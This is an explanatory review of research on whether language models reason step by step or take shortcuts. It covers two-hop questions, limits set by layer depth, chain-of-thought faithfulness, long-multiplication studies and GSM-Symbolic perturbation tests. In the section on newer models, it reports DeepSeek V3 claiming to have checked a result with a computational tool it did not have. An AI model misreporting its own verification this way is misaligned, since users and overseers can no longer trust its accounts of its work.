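# Shortcuts and Step-by-Step Computation in Language Models' Multi-Step Reasoning

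## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as working through the steps

A language model can solve a multi-step problem, such as an arithmetic or planning problem, by computing the intermediate results and using them to get the answer. This is called decomposition. The model can also take a shortcut, skipping intermediate results that the problem seems to require. Either method can produce the right answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

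The correct ending to "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the sentence, the bridge entity. A model can reach Austin in at least three ways. Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training text that it goes straight from one name to the other without using Texas. It may instead work out Texas internally and use that to find Austin without writing the step down, which is latent reasoning. Or it may write "Dallas is in Texas" and use the written word "Texas" to find the capital.

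A model can use these routes together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and found that the model took the unwritten step through Texas while also recalling the answer directly.

### How a model gets from question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so information stored at "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron, processes the information at each position separately.

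Each position has its own running list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it, and that result stays there unless a later layer removes it. On the silent route to Austin, some layers add numbers that stand for Texas, and later layers read those numbers and add others that make the word "Austin" more likely. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and one run from the input to the next token is a forward pass. In OpenAI's GPT-3, each forward pass goes once through all 96 layers. The program then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again.

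A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022, researchers found that models gave better answers to simple logic and math problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without being asked because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever tended to come before a rewarded answer.

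That training puts little direct pressure on the chain itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain to the model's activations, because the reward shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer. Training therefore rewards a reasoning model for writing text that helps it reach the answer, but doesn't directly reward it for describing its own computation correctly. When an ordinary model writes its steps on request, they are under the same pressure to look helpful as everything else it writes, so findings about one type of model may not hold for the other.

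### Why the number of layers limits the number of steps

Within one forward pass, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in a network with L layers. A longer question gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. A hard question also gets the same number of layers as an easy one, a point that *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits to early work on written scratchpads.

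A model can get past the limit of a single pass by writing out intermediate results. Once it has written "Texas", that token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and all the layers can work on it. In a transformer, this is the only way for a result from a late layer to get back to an early one. A model that writes a hundred tokens makes a hundred passes, each of which can build on the ones before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

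The limit applies only to steps that have to happen one after another, not to the total amount of work. A person adding sixteen numbers does fifteen additions in a row. A network can add them as eight pairs at once, then add the eight sums as four pairs, and finish in four rounds. A computation graph shows the difference. It is a diagram of a procedure in which each node is an intermediate value and each arrow shows what that value was computed from. The length of the longest path through the graph is the procedure's serial depth.

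Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, used this measure to calculate upper bounds on how much serial work a transformer can do between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 sequential operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. A single addition or multiplication counts as an operation, so the number of steps a person would recognize is far smaller. The bounds describe what the design permits, and trained models may use much less.

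Some problems are hard to split into parts that can be computed in parallel. He and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the combined effect of a long list of shuffles, where each shuffle rearranges the result of the one before. Models that had to answer immediately did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which this happened. Models that wrote down the running result after every shuffle solved lists of every length tested, up to 128.

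The Dallas question is much easier than this. The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that two hops can fit in one pass, so a model that writes "Texas" may not have needed to. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish tasks on which a model must write its steps from tasks on which it only tends to. On a long enough list of shuffles, the text has to contain the running result in some form, but the limit on depth does not guarantee that a human reader could recognize it.

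### Three questions that often get run together

People who argue over whether a model "really" reasons may be asking any of three questions: whether the model builds its answer from intermediate results; if so, whether those results reach the answer through the activations or through the written text; and whether the text describes what happened. The third question is about faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful chain to identify the factors that causally mattered and get the relations between them right, but not to spell out every internal operation.

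The Dallas question is enough to show that the answers can come apart.

| What the model does | Does it build the answer from Texas? | What carries Texas to the answer? | Does the text describe what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight from Dallas to Austin and writes only "Austin" | No | Nothing | There is no text to judge |
| Works out Texas silently and writes only "Austin" | Yes | Activations | There is no text to judge |
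| Writes "Dallas is in Texas" and uses that sentence to find Austin | Yes | Written text | Yes |
| Writes "Dallas is in Texas" but gets Austin straight from Dallas | No | Nothing | No |
| Writes "Dallas is in Texas" but gets Austin from a Texas it worked out silently | Yes | Activations | Roughly, though the answer did not depend on it |

Three of these cases produce identical text, with true sentences and sound logic, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone. Whether an accurate sentence that doesn't affect the conclusion counts as faithful depends on the definition. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because they require the written steps to affect the conclusion.

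A model's account of its steps can differ from the steps it used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it got 95. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the network combined the two results. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had used intermediate results without writing them down, and its explanation named the wrong ones. Because the explanation came after the answer, it could not have contributed to it. The example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not that steps written before the answer would have had no effect on it.

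Barez and colleagues give an example of a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. The model wrongly writes that the third side is 16, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct total. Following the written steps literally would have given a different number. The 13 came from outside the text, perhaps from a second calculation or from memory of a very common textbook triangle.

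Keeping the questions apart also makes the public dispute easier to follow. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought are closer to "mumblings" that help a model retrieve something useful, and that models probably do not learn the underlying algorithm most of the time. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI answered that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released after its model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. The released text was a rewritten summary, but even the raw text would not settle the dispute. Given the limit on depth, a proof that long almost certainly needed written working, but that does not show that the sentences describe the computation behind them.

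### Shortcuts that work, in models and in people

The word "shortcut" has a stricter meaning in much of machine learning than it does here. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its examples include rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Here, a shortcut only has to skip the intermediate results, and it may be perfectly reliable. For example, going straight from Dallas to Austin gives the correct answer quickly and with little computation.

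Storage limits this kind of recall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a giant lookup table can replace any function on inputs of fixed size if it holds the answer for every possible input. A model could plausibly memorize the sums for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but there are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, which is too many to store.

People mix recall and calculation too. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) explains that a person may solve 5 + 7 by retrieving 12 from memory, going through 5 + 5 = 10, or counting up from 5. Only retrieval needs no interim results. Participants in *Give or Take*, a study of mental arithmetic, reported solving about 63% of additions by retrieval, 24% by counting and 10% by transforming the problem. With practice, children come to remember sums that they used to count, and *Developmental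 brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* describes how they then use those sums as steps in larger ones, such as solving 8 + 6 through 8 + 2 and 10 + 4. When models break a problem into steps, they also rely on recall for the most basic ones. "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a memorized fact, but recalling it is a legitimate step in the Dallas question, so whether recall counts as a shortcut depends on the problem being solved.

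People also don't always know whether they remembered an answer or worked it out. Most psychologists hold that adults retrieve small sums such as 2 + 3 from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the view that adults instead count, too fast to notice. If they are right, someone who says "I just remembered" is giving an unfaithful report of how they got the answer.

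### What each kind of experiment can show

Researchers have three things they can change: the problem, the written text and the activations.

The oldest way to test for a shortcut is to change the problem, which requires no access to the model's internals. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to go by location. The moved pictures were out of distribution, meaning they differed from the training examples in a stated way. The equivalent for a two-hop question is to ask about a town whose name almost never appears near that of its state capital.

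Failure on changed versions of a problem is evidence that a model is pattern matching, or answering based on similarity to training inputs. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can also make a mistake while following the right procedure, as people do in long multiplication. Success suggests that the model uses a more general method, but it does not show whether the model carried out the steps in its activations or in text.

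Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. If the model takes up the error, the text is constraining what comes next. If it still gets the right answer, the step may never have mattered, or the model may have relied on it in the original run and recomputed the value when it met a wrong one. Jia and Mu claim only that the text does or does not constrain the answer, and they leave open whether it describes the computation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models,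 so outsiders mostly run these experiments on smaller open models.

The most direct way to find a silent intermediate result is to change the activations. Detecting a trace of Texas inside the network is not enough, because a network can contain information it does not use. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call for causal tests for this reason in their survey, *Opening the Black Box*. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues similarly replaced Texas with California in the activations for the Dallas sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento". According to Barez and colleagues, only methods that look inside the model can catch a shortcut hidden beneath a coherent and correct chain. But these methods are laborious and often fail. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on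 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

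## Long multiplication and logic puzzles

Long multiplication is useful for studying shortcuts because its steps are agreed on and experimenters can make a problem harder by adding digits. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it to argue that language models solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to pieces they saw in training, and that this stops working as problems grow. They ran their tests between January and May 2023, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. The argument is still debated, and later work has refined some parts of it and weakened others.

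One of the other two tasks was a logic grid puzzle, sometimes called Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. In the other, the list task, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

### The steps of 7 × 49 as a graph

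The school method for 7 × 49 starts with 7 × 9 = 63. You write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you work out 7 × 4 = 28, add the carried 6 to get 34, and put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The computation graph has a node for each of these values, including the input digits, and arrows run to each computed value from the values used to produce it. For example, arrows run from 28 and 6 to 34.

The longest path runs from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, so the graph's depth is four. Width should reflect how many values a solver has to track at once, but Dziri and colleagues define it differently. They take each node's shortest distance from an input and report the most common distance, which is not a count of values. Their measure of average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, is easier to interpret and equals 9 / 4 = 2.25 for this graph. The models' accuracy fell as this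 number rose.

In the graph of a logic puzzle, each node after the clues is a partly filled grid. In one puzzle with three houses, Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan live next to each other. Those two neighbors must live in the middle house and one end house, so the basketball fan lives at the other end. Since Arnold has house 3, Eric has house 1 and Peter has house 2. The clue that Eric's Toyota is directly to the left of the Ford helps only after Eric's house is known, and it puts the Ford at house 2.

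### Digits a model can guess

A model can get a product wrong and still get some of its digits right. To predict which ones, Dziri and colleagues calculated how much certain input digits reveal about an output digit. Their measure is relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output digit Y, a measure of how uncertain Y is before you look at the input. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the input digits X. The result is 0 if knowing X doesn't help predict Y and 1 if X determines Y.

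The last digits of two numbers score 1 for the last digit of their product because they determine it. For example, any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3. The two first digits score about 0.79 for the product's first digit. If one three-digit number starts with 3 and the other with 4, the product lies between 120,000 and 199,101, so it has to start with 1, but some other pairs of first digits leave more than one possibility. The product's next-to-last digit is much harder to guess. The two last digits score only about 0.10 for it, and no other pair does better.

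The models followed this pattern. They often got the first and last digits right even when the whole product was wrong, and they were also good at predicting the number of trailing zeros. Multiplying the last digits is not a shortcut, since it is the first step of long multiplication and fully determines the last digit of the answer. Estimating the first digit from the two leading digits is a shortcut because it skips the carries. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combined an exact last digit with an estimate when it added 36 and 59, which was enough for a short sum. These methods can't produce the middle digits of a long product, which depend on almost every digit of the input.

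A model can also predict part of the answer to the list task from only part of the list. Even in a list of ten numbers, the first three provide 97% of the information about whether to pick the first one.

### Inside and outside the trained range

With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers got longer. Showing GPT-4 worked solutions helped for most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero on the hardest problems.

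To test whether the models had simply seen too little multiplication, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These ranged from one digit by one digit up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones.

They also trained GPT-3 on full written solutions, with every partial product and carry spelled out, for products of up to three digits by two. Again it was nearly perfect inside that range and failed outside it. Training for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them, did not produce grokking, a late jump in generalization seen on other tasks. To check whether the failure came from how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, they trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on 90 million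 products with one token per digit, and it also did poorly. GPT-3 trained on about 41,000 logic puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes failed on larger puzzles.

A child who has learned to multiply three-digit numbers can also multiply five-digit numbers, though slowly and with some mistakes. GPT-3 had not learned a method that works at any length, but it had not just memorized answers either, because the test problems within the trained range were new to it.

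### The evidence for matching pieces

*Faith and Fate* proposes that the model does something between memorizing answers and learning the method. Training exposes the model to many fragments of calculations, and it answers a new problem correctly when it can piece the calculation together from familiar fragments. Dziri and colleagues call this linearized subgraph matching, "linearized" because the model receives the graph as a line of text.

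They tested this by taking each value in the model's written solution, together with everything that led to it, and counting how often that exact fragment occurred in the training data. For the 34 in 7 × 49, the fragment includes 28, 63 and the carried 6. In both multiplication and the list task, the fragments were much more common in training for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

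You would expect this from a model that reuses familiar fragments, but also from one that has learned a rule imperfectly and applies it best to the digits it has practiced most. A better test would change how often a fragment appears in training while keeping its difficulty the same. The paper's evidence is a correlation, and its limitations section acknowledges that establishing more about the written solutions would have required access to the activations.

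They also sorted the mistakes in the written steps. Suppose a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 53. This is a local error, because the model performed the operation incorrectly on correct inputs. If it then carries the 5 and writes 28 + 5 = 33, that is a propagation error, a correct operation on a wrong value. If it instead writes 28 + 5 = 34, that is a restoration error, because 34 is the correct value for the problem but does not follow from what the model wrote.

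Nearly all values close to the inputs were correct, but the share of correct values fell toward zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors, so single steps were mostly correct and most wrong values came from building on earlier mistakes. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task. In multiplication, the model had not trained on four-by-two-digit problems, and 82.3% of its correct answers to them came with at least one wrong step.

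Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, since the original training text may contain many products without their working. That is possible, but there are 810,000 products of this size, and most must be rare in any text. The model may also have computed part of the answer in its activations, as it may have done with the triangle whose hypotenuse changed from 16 to 13. The figure shows that most of these correct answers did not follow strictly from the written steps, but it covers only correct answers, and there were few of those outside the trained range.

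### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that these models fail on long problems even if each step is nearly reliable. If a problem needs n independent steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. At a 1% error rate, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The formal version adds a small term for wrong steps that happen to combine into the right answer.

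In many problems, each step works on the result of the one before. Let s_n be the chance that the value is right after n steps. There are two ways for it to be right. Either the previous value was right and the new step succeeded, or the previous value was wrong and the new step somehow led back to the right one, which happens with probability at most c. So

s_n ≤ (1 − ε) s_(n−1) + c (1 − s_(n−1))

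and as the chain gets longer, the upper limit on success settles at c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, in which case failure becomes almost certain. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. With ε fixed at 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Chance c of recovering at each step | Highest success rate after 100 steps | Highest success rate for very long chains |
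|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

They argue that c is tiny because a step that starts from a wrong number can reach the right one only by luck. This is reasonable for a model that never checks its work. But a reasoning model that rereads its work and redoes bad lines can recover without luck. If it has a one-in-ten chance of fixing an error at each later step, the length of the chain has almost no effect on accuracy. Their own data also suggest that recovery should not be ignored, since more than four-fifths of the correct four-by-two-digit answers came from chains that contained an error.

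A bigger problem is that any person or system that used the right method but made occasional mistakes would show the same decline as problems got longer. A gradual decline is therefore weak evidence of pattern matching. GPT-3's sharp drop at the edge of its training range is much better evidence.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested the formula on addition. They gave models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Many of the mistakes involved what they call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10 and a difference of one decides whether to carry. They selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what independent mistakes would produce, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

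The models also made mistakes unrelated to accumulation. They often misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one had shifted sideways by a few places. GPT-5, which made mostly this kind of mistake, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, and the leftover digits seem to cause errors. Misalignment and close carries together explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

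### A definition of pattern matching that makes predictions

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined "pattern matching" precisely enough to predict which problems a pattern matcher can solve. Without such a definition, the phrase is loose and easy to apply to a failure after the fact.

A learner that knows nothing about states could still name Houston's state bird after seeing only three facts: Dallas with "capital" gives Austin, Houston with "capital" gives Austin, and Dallas with "state bird" gives mockingbird. Houston and Dallas gave the same answer in the one context they shared, so the learner can swap one for the other and answer "mockingbird".

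Two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same output in all of them. Coverage is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from a training example through a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments. Pattern matching is then defined as generalization within coverage. If the training data never mention El Paso, a question about El Paso's state bird is outside coverage.

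The number k is how many shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two inputs as interchangeable. Texas and Florida have the same state bird, the mockingbird, so a learner that accepts a single shared context could decide that Dallas and Miami are interchangeable, and then name Austin as the capital of Miami's state.

Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on an artificial version of this problem. One random table turned the first two of three input tokens into a hidden value, and another turned that value and the third token into the answer. Because the tables were random, the models had no other regularities to use. With 50 possible tokens and 10,000 training examples, the models learned test items faster and better when the training data contained more shared contexts for them. On items outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

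That chance score is weak evidence about transformers, because every test item outside coverage used at least one table entry that never appeared in training, and no learner can work out a random entry it has never seen. The results inside coverage are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, every test item that used only familiar entries was already reachable for a learner with k = 1, but the models needed about 20,000 examples before they reliably got such items right.

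Chang and colleagues proved that if a learner generalizes only within coverage, the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of possible tokens. The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k rises. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data requirement by nearly five. For a three-hop problem, the measured exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the requirement by about six. Making the model about 20 times bigger hardly changed the measured exponents.

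The models also produced similar activations for inputs that shared a hidden value, and replacing those activations changed the answers. In the city example, this would be like forming an internal stand-in for Texas because Texan cities behave alike. A pattern matcher in this sense can therefore build and use an intermediate result, so evidence that a model relies on patterns from training does not show that it skips the steps.

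#### When one input matters twice

Swapping gets harder if the same token affects the answer along two paths. In another version of the task, the second token helped determine the hidden value and also went directly into the final table. Two inputs with the same hidden value were then interchangeable only if they also had the same second token. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, the models did not fully generalize in a normal training run. After 36,000 passes through the data, one reached 96%, but it had formed a separate version of the hidden value for each second token.

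Multiplication has the same structure. The 7 in 7 × 49 is used in both 7 × 9 and 7 × 4, and when both numbers have several digits, every digit is used in several partial products.

Training the models to write the hidden value before the answer solved part of the problem. It lowered the exponent for three hops from 2.58 to 1.76, and problems with two, three and five hops had almost the same exponent, as if the model were solving a series of one-hop problems. On the task with path ambiguity, it improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, and the activations still depended partly on the second token.

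Arithmetic has regularities that random tables lack. Swapping the two numbers in a product doesn't change the result, and the same times table works in every column. Chang and colleagues list both kinds of regularity as ways to generalize beyond coverage. GPT-3 failed on longer products because it did not use the second. It could multiply digits and carry in short numbers, but it did not apply those operations to columns it had not been trained on.

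### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

A two-layer transformer can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network in two ways on 80,800 problems. When trained only on questions and answers, it got less than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The other training run started with written steps included and removed eight tokens from those steps after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The resulting network got 100% of products right.

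To get a digit of the answer, you add up the products of all the digit pairs that belong in its column, then add the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. Columns in the middle have the most pairs, and their carries depend on everything to the right. The network that failed first learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. Looking at one or two input digits helps least in predicting those four.

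In the network that succeeded, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer retrieved them. This is latent reasoning with clear intermediate results. Bai and colleagues then removed the need for written steps by adding a training signal that rewarded the network for predicting the running total in each column, and accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%.

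A transformer has enough capacity for the calculation, at least at a fixed length, but training on answers alone can get stuck after the model learns the easy digits, which may explain the earlier failures. Making the model larger may also help more than the results from small networks suggest. The paper cites an earlier attempt in which a model with two billion parameters leveled off at 95% accuracy.

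Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of long multiplication to long-range dependencies, the need to combine digits that are far apart in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disagrees and attributes it to writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers. Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. Multiplying them then only requires repeating one simple rule that slides values diagonally into a single column and moves carries one cell at a time. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

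That network had a lot of help, since the grid already contained all the digit products, training included the correct result of every step, and the program applied the rule as many times as necessary. Transformers with the same help learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. In Wei's view, the difficulty is in repeating an easy rule reliably. This fits the GPT-3 results, where written steps gave the model room to repeat the procedure, but it still did not do so at new lengths.

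### How newer models multiply

The best models of 2026 far exceed the 59% score. In *LLM Mental Math*, the developer sanand0 (2025) gave 67 models seven multiplications, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right. As of May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem.

This was an informal test, and the nine-digit problem is a poor one for detecting shortcuts because its digits run down and up in order and its answer may well be in the training text. A rounding error also made its 2025 answer key wrong, so the jump from no successes to perfect scores may be partly an artifact. The written solutions are more revealing. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, which sensibly simplifies the calculation but produces a different graph from the school method. DeepSeek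 V3 claimed to have checked a result with a "reliable computational tool" that it did not have.

Training a model to reason at length has not always helped with multiplication. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from three rounds of ten multiplications of five-digit numbers. OpenAI's o1 got all 30 right, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, got 28. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, got 4, even though it made no mistakes on a set of algebra problems.

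The amount of calculation a problem requires still predicts failure in many models. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) roughly estimates the number of operations by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of nonzero digits. Accuracy fell sharply as this figure rose and was often close to zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The nine-digit problem that the three leading models solved has a value of 324. The models in the study could read the numbers almost perfectly in text, images and audio, so the errors came from the calculation.

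Changing the number base is a harder test of whether a model has the general method. In base 7, the steps of long multiplication stay the same, but the familiar times table no longer works. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested small reasoning models this way. They solved every base-10 addition problem and had the most trouble with base-7 multiplication. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of unsolved base-7 products rose from 6% to 74% when the problem size went from 3 to 4. A person would also slow down in base 7, but someone who could solve the smaller problems would be unlikely to fail so suddenly at the next size.

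## School mathematics problems with changed wording and numbers

If a model solves a word problem by working through its steps, it should still get the right answer when the names and numbers change but the steps stay the same. In a perturbation test, researchers make such changes and measure how much accuracy falls. They take a large drop as a sign that the model relied on the original wording.

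*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes an example problem in which a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The task is to find the cost of a 60-minute call. The table applies three changes to this problem. The added clause comes from the paper, and the other two changes are invented in the same style.

| Change | New text | Working | Answer |
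|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $6 + $25 | $31 |
| New names and numbers | A call from a ship costs $0.70 a minute for 20 minutes, then $0.40. The call lasts 50 minutes. | $14 + $12 | $26 |
| Added clause | After 25 minutes, the price drops again to $0.30. | $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 | $24 |
| Irrelevant fact | Calls cost 10% less last year. | $6 + $25 | $31 |

Changing the names and numbers doesn't change the steps. The extra clause adds a calculation, so lower accuracy may only mean that the problem is harder. The irrelevant fact doesn't change the calculation, but the solver has to recognize that it should be ignored. A model that uses every number in the problem might take 10% off and answer $27.90.

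### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and filled it in 50 ways. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to think step by step. They also made versions with added clauses and one with an irrelevant statement. These are some of the scores, in percent correct.

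| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered many models' scores by a few points but barely affected GPT-4o's. Adding irrelevant statements lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant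 statement, though some weaker models improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models imitated solution steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

### Was the drop from new numbers real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made a detailed statistical objection to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had treated variation in a model's score between sets of 100 questions as a warning sign. Some variation is unavoidable if a model makes occasional slips. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 questions, so scores from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable.

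They then tested whether each model's drop was too large to be due to chance. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. The combined results gave weak evidence of a decline. But with only 100 original questions, a test like this can easily miss a real drop of five points, so the result doesn't show that the other models were unaffected.

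The new numbers were also larger. One original question has 62 toys, but its template uses a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and her coauthors estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

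In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names it contains, so it is a mistake to model the answers as weighted coin flips. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply is somewhat convincing when only names change, because the arithmetic stays the same. It is less convincing when the numbers change, because a solver can understand a problem and still add wrongly.

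Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with an analysis that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. They confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

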